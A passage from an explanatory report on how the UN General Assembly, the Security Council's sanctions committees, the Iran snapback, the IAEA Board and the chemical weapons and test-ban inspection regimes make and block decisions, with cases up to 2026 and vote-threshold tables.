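The 2022 veto also prompted a more modest reform. Global Issues' *UN General Assembly mandates meeting in wake of any Security Council veto* (2022) reports that on 26 April that year the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a text that Liechtenstein introduced on behalf of 83 cosponsors. That text, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), requires the Assembly's president to hold a debate on the situation within ten working days of any veto and gives the vetoing state the right to speak first. It also invites the Council to send the Assembly a special report at least 72 hours before the debate.

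The debate happens automatically, so no government has to risk offending a permanent member by asking for it. The only exception is when the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation.

The Assembly does not have to adopt anything at the end, which limits the pressure on the state that used its veto. About a year later, at a debate on the use of the veto, the Assembly's president warned that the exchange could not be "just a pro forma event", according to the UN meeting summary. Lithuania, speaking also for Estonia and Latvia, called the rule a remarkable step towards accountability.

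China and Russia triggered the rule again on 17 September 2026 by vetoing a resolution on Iran. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. That was the tenth weekday after the vote, so the Assembly used almost all the time the rule allows.

### What the Assembly still cannot do

The Assembly's recommendations do not bind anyone. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer any question that requires "action" to the Council, and the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that "action" here means coercive action. The Assembly may recommend that states send troops or stop trading with an aggressor, but each government decides for itself whether to do so. After the votes on Ukraine, many governments imposed their own sanctions on Russia, while many others kept trading with it.

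The General Assembly cannot expel a UN member or suspend its rights unless the Security Council recommends it, and a permanent member can veto that recommendation. The Assembly has more power over bodies it created, such as the UN Human Rights Council. It suspended Russia from that body on 7 April 2022 by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions.

These remedies all address cases in which the Council has done too little. Uniting for Peace applies when disagreement among the permanent members has prevented action, and the debate rule applies when one of them has cast a veto. Neither helps a state that thinks the Council has gone too far. In the 1990s, for example, the Assembly could not have ended the embargo on Iraq even by a unanimous vote.

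### Listing terrorism suspects by silence

The Council has sometimes reversed the default, so that a measure takes effect unless somebody stops it. One example is the sanctions committee it set up in 1999 under resolution 1267, which at first covered the Taliban and soon al-Qaida as well. All Council members sit on the committee, which decides by consensus.

To save time, the committee listed people under a no-objection procedure. A government proposed a name and the secretariat circulated it. If no committee member objected within 48 hours (later ten working days), the name went on the list, and every state then had to freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry.

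A single objection could stop a listing, but this protected suspects less than it appeared to, because committee members had little evidence to judge by and little time to ask for more. After the attacks of September 2001, they were also reluctant to obstruct a US proposal. The committee added many names within months.

Removing a name also required consensus, so a single member, perhaps the one that had proposed the name, could keep a person on the list indefinitely. Members' right to object might have protected a suspect before he was listed, but it worked against him afterwards. The US committee behind the Megaspeed listing has a similar imbalance.

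The people on the list had no hearing to contest their listing. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, writes that the Council suspended individuals' due process rights and counts this among the emergency powers that international bodies have given themselves.

The pressure for change came largely from courts. The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The judgment meant that EU states might be unable to carry out a UN listing without breaching EU law, although the Court did not claim to review the Security Council's own decision.

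In December 2009 the Council created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal from the list. Under resolution 1989 of June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommended removal, the name came off after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agreed to keep it. A single member could no longer keep a name on the list by refusing its consent in the committee, but it could ask to send the case to the full Council, which had another 60 days to decide. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012. The reform covered only this list, and people on the Council's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure.

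### The Iran snapback

The Council used another reversed default for Iran. In July 2015, its resolution 2231 endorsed Iran's nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The resolution provided for lifting the UN's earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but under the ordinary rules Russia or China could have vetoed that.

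The solution, known as snapback, was to make the Council vote on whether to continue the relief. According to *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025), any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the relief in place. If the draft failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

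Opponents of the sanctions therefore needed nine votes and no veto to stop them. A veto usually protects a state from sanctions, but here France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each use one to block continued relief, whatever the other fourteen members wanted. The arrangement was due to end when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council's president declined to take the request further.

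France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the nuclear deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in breach, 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), their letter cited, among other evidence, a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The 30 days left some room for diplomacy, and on 10 September the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced an agreement with Iran. But it set no deadlines for Iran and does not seem to have satisfied the three governments.

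South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft to continue the relief. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, while nine members voted against and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft would have failed even if all ten elected members had voted for it, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it.

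China and Russia then proposed to extend the deal and resolution 2231 by six months. The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in Europe.

Russia and China maintain that none of this had legal effect. In a letter of 2 September, they and Iran argued that the three European governments had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some national sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, governments that broke the deal could not invoke its penalties. The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notice that it believed there was a serious breach.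 France later told the Council that it had never violated the deal.

The British reading fits the wording of the trigger better, because the test is what the notifying state "believes", which leaves the other members little to examine. The Russian and Chinese argument also has some legal support. In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice recognised the principle that a party cannot keep the rights it claims under a relationship if it fails to fulfil its own obligations under it. The drafters had not named a court or other neutral body to decide whether a notification was valid, so the dispute went back to the divided Council.

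### Iran sanctions in 2026

Most Council members treat the sanctions as binding. In June 2026 France, the United Kingdom and the United States joined Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates in calling on every UN member to apply them, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Russia and China say the sanctions ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired. Russia told members in September that the Council had "concluded its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue", as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports.

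China and Russia could not veto the return of the sanctions on Iran, but they have obstructed their enforcement. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 the Council had still not agreed on a chair for the Iran sanctions committee, which left the committee unable to work. Diplomats told the newspaper that China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* recounts that Pakistan's delegate said in March that the dispute was also preventing agreement on the chairs of the Council's other committees, and that he proposed handling the Iran committee separately.

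On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the expert panel's mandate. The restored sanctions had no end date, so ending them would take a resolution that the Western members could veto. The panel's mandate expired every year, so Russia and China could end it by vetoing a renewal. Russia had closed the panel on North Korea in the same way in March 2024.

The distinction between procedural and other decisions has also determined what the two countries can do. In 2026, three Council votes had the same tally but two different outcomes, much as happened over Ukraine in 2022.

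| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2022 | Demand that Russia leave Ukraine | 11 | 1 | 3 | Vetoed |
| 27 February 2022 | Call an emergency session of the Assembly | 11 | 1 | 3 | Adopted |
| 10 March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the Iran sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Adopted |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the Iran expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
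| 27 October 2026 | Hold a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Adopted |

The October meeting, described in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026), went ahead despite Russian and Chinese opposition because adopting an agenda is a procedural decision, which cannot be vetoed. The majority can therefore keep Iran under discussion, but it cannot renew the panel of investigators over a veto.

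In the Assembly's debate on 1 October, the United Kingdom said that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder but that the sanctions remained "fully in force", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, alleged that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, and said that independent experts should investigate this kind of activity. He announced that the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that he did not explain how it would work. Eleven governments set a precedent in October 2024 when they formed a monitoring team for North Korea. Such a team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and other states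 have no duty under the Charter to cooperate with it.

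## The IAEA: Director General, Board of Governors and General Conference

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors work under a safeguards agreement between the agency and each inspected state, so a Security Council veto cannot end their mandate, but they still need the state to let them in. Iran has kept them away from its stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, although the agency has long aimed to check such material every month.

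### Who may do what

The General Conference, the plenary organ, meets once a year, and each of the roughly 180 member states has one vote. The Board of Governors, the executive organ, has 35 members and decides when to meet, in practice about five times a year. Under Article VII of the Statute of the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General, the executive head, for four years with the Conference's approval. He works under the Board's control and may not take instructions from any government.

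Article XII.C of the Statute lays down what happens when inspectors find a breach.

1. The inspectors report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to put matters right at once.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for supplied materials and equipment back.

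The Statute dates from 1956, when governments expected the agency to supply much of the world's nuclear material. Its penalties therefore hurt states that depend on foreign help but have little effect on those that have built their own plants. The Statute also sets no deadline for the report to the Security Council, and the Board has twice delayed a report on Iran.

The wider membership has little control over any of this. The Conference can debate the Board's work, ask it for reports and send back its budget. It can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority, but only on the Board's recommendation. It cannot reverse a finding of non-compliance. Article V requires the Conference to approve the agency's reports to the UN but makes an exception for reports on non-compliance, so the Conference cannot block them.

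### Seats on the Board

The Conference exerts its influence mainly by electing 22 of the Board's members under Article VI. Twenty seats belong to fixed regions: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to the Far East and to South East Asia and the Pacific. The other two rotate among groups of regions in Africa and Asia. Elected members serve two years and cannot run again immediately for the same kind of seat.

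The outgoing Board designates the remaining members, in practice 13. It must choose the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced state in each region not represented among the ten. Producing uranium and other source materials counts as nuclear technology, which helps mining countries. Designated members serve one-year terms, but the Board can designate them again each year, so the leading nuclear states can stay on it indefinitely.

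No member has a veto. Apart from the budget, most decisions need only a majority of the members who vote for or against, if at least two-thirds of the Board (24 members) attend. Unlike in the Security Council, abstentions favour neither side, so a government that dislikes a resolution but does not want to defend the accused state can abstain without helping to defeat the resolution.

### How the agency sets its clock

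The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on how much nuclear material a bomb requires and how long a state would need to turn that material into bomb parts. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), gives the objective of safeguards as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material.

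A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components, assuming it has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made the other parts of the weapon. It excludes transport and final assembly.

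In a 2001 glossary, the IAEA derived the detection goals from these conversion times. The goals apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material or activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
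| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a diversion by the end of the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into weapon components. For metal, the detection goal is three or four times the conversion time, so a well-prepared state could finish the components before the next scheduled check. The agency relies on the risk of discovery to deter such a state, as well as on catching it in time.

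Inspectors also check samples instead of every item. In 2001 they planned their sampling to give a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where the agency wanted high confidence, and a 20% chance where it accepted low confidence. They usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

The IAEA now adapts its checks more closely to each state. Its 2022 glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times but defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon. Planners then set performance targets for each state.

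### Notice and access

Under the model agreement, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most other facilities. They may carry out some routine inspections without notice. The agreement limits routine inspection of each reactor to the equivalent of 50 inspector-days a year, and confines routine inspectors to agreed "strategic points" and the facility's records.

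These rules work for sites that a state has declared, but before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside declared facilities that passed inspection. In 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The text appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026).

Article 4 of the protocol requires at least 24 hours' written notice for access, with reasons. Inspectors visiting a site for an inspection or a check of its design can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may have officials accompany them, as long as this causes no delay, and can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs.

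The agency has weaker access to places the state has not declared. It can ask to visit any location in the country, but at first only to take environmental samples, such as dust that might contain traces of uranium. Under Article 5, a state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means. A state could use this clause to keep inspectors out of the building they asked to see.

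States choose whether to accept the protocol, which binds them once it is in force. It was in force for 141 states by 31 March 2023, according to an IAEA leaflet. Iran has never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In a state without the protocol, the agency's main legal route to a suspicious undeclared site is a special inspection.

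### Special inspections and urgent demands

Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows a special inspection when the agency considers the information provided by the state, including its explanations, to be inadequate. Paragraph 77 then requires the agency and the state to consult at once. The agency may obtain access to additional places "in agreement with the State", so the Director General cannot send inspectors there on his own authority.

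If the state refuses, it can ask the Board to consider the question and can take part in the discussion. Either side can also go to arbitration. Each has 30 days to appoint an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to elect a third, so two months may pass before the tribunal is complete.

Paragraph 18 prevents a state from using a dispute to gain time. If the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that an action is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even while the dispute is pending.

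Paragraph 19 deals with a state that still does not satisfy the agency. If the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, it may report to the Security Council and use the Statute's other measures where they apply. It does not have to find that the state diverted anything. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take such a finding to arbitration.

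A state therefore cannot protect itself by hiding evidence, because the lack of evidence is grounds for a report. The rule is harsh on an innocent government that closes a building for military reasons. Such a government is protected by its right to be heard and by the Board's judgement.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The following month, the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, so it might have had more than it declared.

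Two undeclared buildings at Yongbyon seemed likely to hold reprocessing waste that could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. The government called them military sites and refused access. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both.

North Korea refused, and the Board met in closed session on 22 February. Blix showed the members satellite images from the United States that appeared to show North Korea trying to disguise the sites. North Korea objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile state. The images did not show what was inside the buildings, but they gave the other members evidence to examine besides Blix's account, and the inspectors' own measurements also suggested concealment.

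The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February, 16 days after Blix's request, and gave North Korea a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. This created a new deadline, because a safeguards agreement of this kind lasts only while the state remains in the treaty. On 18 March the Board gave North Korea until the end of the month.

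On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and to report it to the Security Council. China, which could have vetoed a Council resolution, voted against but had no veto on the Board.

The process took 51 days from the formal request, although the first discrepancies had appeared in the summer of 1992. It then slowed down in the Security Council, which adopted resolution 825 on 11 May. The resolution called on North Korea to honour its agreement but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect. Inspectors never got into the two buildings, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

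Blix's request remains unusual. The agency had carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992, but at the Romanian government's invitation. No Director General is known to have made another formal request in the three decades after 1993, probably partly because a refusal turns a technical disagreement into a crisis, and the North Korean case suggested that such a crisis was unlikely to end in access.

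### Iran, 2002–2006

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Iran's safeguards agreement had been in force since 15 May 1974 (IAEA, *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The agency investigated and found that Iran had concealed nuclear material and experiments for about 18 years.

The Board used its urgent power in September 2003, when it gave Iran until the end of October to remedy its failures. Iran admitted past breaches rather than refusing outright, as North Korea had done. In October it agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend uranium enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which it applied voluntarily until early 2006.

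In November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's breaches but avoided the word "non-compliance". A formal finding of non-compliance would have required the Board to report to the Security Council, and several governments feared that this would end Iran's cooperation. The Statute's automatic reporting requirement thus gave the Board a reason to delay the finding.

Iran resumed uranium conversion, which prepares uranium for enrichment, in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but postponed reporting the case to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 it voted to report the case, by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The finding came just over three years after the exile group's disclosure, and the decision to report took another four months.

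The delay had some value. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for part of that time, and inspectors saw more than the ordinary agreement allowed. After the decision to refer the case, Iran stopped applying the protocol and went ahead with enrichment. A quicker referral might have ended this access sooner. But each month of negotiation showed Iran that the Board would tolerate a serious breach if the offer of cooperation was good enough.

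The Board's discretion also invites complaints of unequal treatment. In November 2004 it expressed serious concern about undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments in South Korea but made no finding of non-compliance. The quantities were tiny and South Korea was cooperating, but Article XII.C lists neither factor as a criterion.

### The votes of June and November 2025

In June and November 2024 the Board again told Iran to take essential and urgent steps, this time to explain traces of uranium at undeclared locations. Iran did not comply. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

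China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven members abstained and two did not vote, according to a BBC report carried by the Saudi Gazette. That leaves 19 of the 35 members in favour. Since only 22 members voted for or against, 12 votes in favour would have been enough. The Board did not immediately report Iran to the Security Council, which left time for talks between Iran and the United States.

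Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, described what followed in a later report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The agency halted its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

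Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. The timing made the accusation easy to believe in Iran, but it does not show that the vote caused the attacks. Israel had prepared for such an operation long before the vote.

On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. According to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* (2025), Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to facilities the attacks had not hit. They still could not inspect the damaged sites.

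The Board adopted another resolution on 20 November 2025, by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. In it, the Board demanded prompt access to Iran's enriched uranium and precise information about it. Tabnak reports that the Board also told the Director General to report before each quarterly meeting on the stock's location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment, and on Iran's centrifuges. Iran informed him the same day that the Cairo agreement was over. Snapback had already restored UN sanctions by then, so the Board had less to threaten Iran with.

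### Inspections in 2026

In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had been diverted. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February, starting a war that further damaged nuclear facilities.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board had made the finding behind the referral 15 months earlier. The Council was already divided over whether the old sanctions were back in force, and Russia and China could veto any new measures.

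Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes this as their only visit to Iran since the attacks of June 2025. That cannot be right if Grossi's statement of November 2025 was accurate, but the claim may refer only to the period after the war began in February.

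The most worrying gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which the agency estimated at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. About 42 kilograms at that enrichment contain the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in one significant quantity, so the stock amounts to more than ten significant quantities. If the uranium is still a pure compound, Iran could in principle turn it into weapon components within weeks, assuming, as the agency does, that all other preparations are complete. The agency's goal was to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not verified the stock for 17 months.

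The attacks also prevented the agency's first inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

On 18 November 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful. This does not mean that the agency has evidence of diversion. He had said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not reach those facilities until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

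In his report, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. Iran's security concern is real, since information about the uranium's location could help an attacker. The model agreement partly accommodates this concern by allowing extra limits on access in unusual circumstances. The state and the agency must then promptly arrange how inspectors can still do their work, and the state cannot use the circumstances to refuse all verification.

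### What the Director General can order

In practice, the Director General can give orders only to his own staff, as when the agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran. Everything else depends on the state's duties under its agreements, or on the Board, so the notice periods of 24 hours and two hours do not give him emergency powers.

| Step | What the Director General can do | What depends on others |
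|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Send inspectors, sometimes without notice | The state must admit them but can reject individual inspectors |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | Require access on 24 or two hours' notice | The protocol must apply in that state |
| Special inspection | Request it | The state must agree, or the Board can demand access |
| Urgent demand | Report the facts to the Board | The Board decides, and the state must then comply |
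| Finding of non-compliance | Pass on the inspectors' report | The Board decides |

A state can keep inspectors out even when the IAEA has a clear right of access. It can also obstruct inspections lawfully. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement allowed. If a state's repeated refusals to accept inspectors impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board, but he cannot impose his own choice of inspector.

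The Director General also cannot stop suspicious material from moving. A state must normally tell the agency at least two weeks before it prepares more than a small amount of nuclear material for export. Inspectors may then identify and seal the material, but paragraph 93 of the model agreement forbids the agency to delay the transfer. The agency therefore has no equivalent of the US government's power to halt a company's exports during an investigation.

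The Director General's influence comes mainly from what he reports and when. The Board can use its urgent power under paragraph 18 only after he has reported, and it bases its findings under paragraph 19 on information he supplies. Blix used this position forcefully in 1993 by making a formal request and showing the Board the satellite images. His successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, listed Iran's failures and breaches in 2003 but left the Board to decide whether they amounted to non-compliance. The Board can also direct the reporting, as it did in November 2025 when it told Grossi how often to report on Iran and what to include.

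## Chemical weapons inspections that go ahead unless blocked within 12 hours

The IAEA's Director General can only ask for a special inspection, and the suspected state can refuse. By contrast, any member of the treaty that bans chemical weapons can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state must let the inspectors in. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. As far as the public record shows, no government has ever demanded one.

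The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, applies the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The OPCW's plenary organ is the Conference of the States Parties, and its executive organ is the Executive Council. The Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, whose inspectors routinely visit facilities that states have declared. The Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives member states the right to demand an inspection of any other place, known as a challenge inspection.

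### From request to access

The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must name the suspected state and the point of entry, describe the size and type of the site, and explain the suspected breach and the information behind it. It can withhold the exact location until the Director-General has to notify the suspected state, so if news of the request leaks from the Council, the suspected state may still not know which building the inspectors want to inspect.

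The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information and helps the state complete it if necessary, but does not judge whether the suspicion is justified. Preparations for the inspection then begin at once, and the Council's deliberations may not delay them. The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the rest of the timetable in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

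| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the request | The Council loses its power to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the suspected state and the Council where the site is |
| 12 hours after arrival at the point of entry | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
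| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The state has taken the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The inspectors get access inside the perimeter |
| 84 hours after access | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The inspected state can propose a wider perimeter than the one requested. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's proposed perimeter applies, but the state must still give access inside the requested perimeter within the same 108-hour limit.

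With only the minimum notice, a state could therefore have 120 hours, or five days, between learning which site the inspectors want and letting them in. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. The inspectors might not reach the perimeter to watch the exits until 48 hours after the notice. Once there, they can take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter and check departing lorries, but not people or private cars. A government could probably remove documents or small samples in five days, though it would find it harder to dismantle a production line or clean up every trace.

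The state has less time at most declared facilities. It must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

### The votes needed to block

Article IX requires a three-quarter majority of all the Council's members to stop an inspection, so at least 31 of the 41 members must vote to block it.

An inspection goes ahead if 30 members vote against it and the other 11 abstain, stay away or are still waiting for instructions. The requesting and suspected states may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, but the threshold is still 31 because the article bases it on all members. The inspection then goes ahead if nine of the 39 abstain.

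If the Council receives a request at 8 p.m. in The Hague, opponents have until 8 a.m. the next day to collect the 31 votes needed to block the inspection. The European Union gives objectors 24 hours when it closes a failing bank. Some draft AI treaties follow the chemical weapons model.

The drafters deliberately made blocking an inspection harder than passing the Council's other decisions. Ordinary decisions on matters of substance need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, according to Ralf Trapp's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). Trapp, a chemist, advised negotiators of the convention and later worked for the OPCW.

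### The test-ban treaty's approval rule

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, an inspection needs the Executive Council's approval to go ahead. The treaty is not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not.

Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), a state that suspects a nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection. The Director-General passes the request to the suspected state within six hours and seeks an explanation, which that state must give within 72 hours. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide on the request within 96 hours, and preparations for the inspection stop unless at least 30 members vote in favour. The two states concerned may speak but not vote. If the Council approves, the inspectors arrive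 within six days of the request.

The slower pace is easier to defend for nuclear tests than for chemical weapons, since a government cannot move the cavity left by an underground explosion. The threshold is also lower than the 34 votes required under the Council's default two-thirds rule, which is set out in the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force.

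Once an inspection is under way, the treaty switches to a blocking rule. The inspectors report within 25 days of approval and continue unless a majority of all members (26) votes within 72 hours to stop them. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs 26 votes in favour.

### One divided council under both rules

Suppose a council of 51 has to decide on an inspection, and neither of the states concerned is a member. Under the test-ban rule, the inspection needs 30 votes to go ahead, whereas under the chemical weapons rule it goes ahead unless 39 members (three quarters of 51, rounded up) vote against it.

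In June 2018 the OPCW's Conference voted to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and that vote suggests how such a council might divide. Trapp records 82 votes for and 24 against among the 152 states attending, so 46 did not vote either way. A council of 51 that split in the same proportions would have about 28 members in favour, 8 against and 15 abstaining, as shown in the second row of the table.

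| For | Against | Abstain | Chemical weapons rule | Test-ban rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 13 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 28 | 8 | 15 | Goes ahead | Fails |
| 8 | 28 | 15 | Goes ahead | Fails |
| 0 | 38 | 13 | Goes ahead | Fails |
| 0 | 39 | 12 | Stopped | Fails |

The 28 supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one but are two votes short under the test-ban rule. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead even if 38 members oppose it and nobody supports it. The 2018 vote is only a rough guide to how governments would vote on an inspection, because it was about a lasting power to investigate rather than a particular site.

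If all 51 members vote and between 13 and 29 of them favour an inspection, it goes ahead under the rule that requires 39 votes to block it, but not under the rule that requires 30 votes to approve it. Blocking becomes impossible once 13 members abstain, and approval once 22 do.

### Safeguards against abuse

This rule favours the accuser, so a hostile state could use it to search a rival's factories and military bases. The convention requires members to refrain from unfounded requests, and the Council can block a request it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. Weak evidence alone is not one of these grounds, so a member that merely doubts the accusation should not vote to block.

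The inspected state's main protection is managed access, under which it negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see and do. It can clear sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can restrict sample analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products. It can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, as long as they choose which ones. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach.

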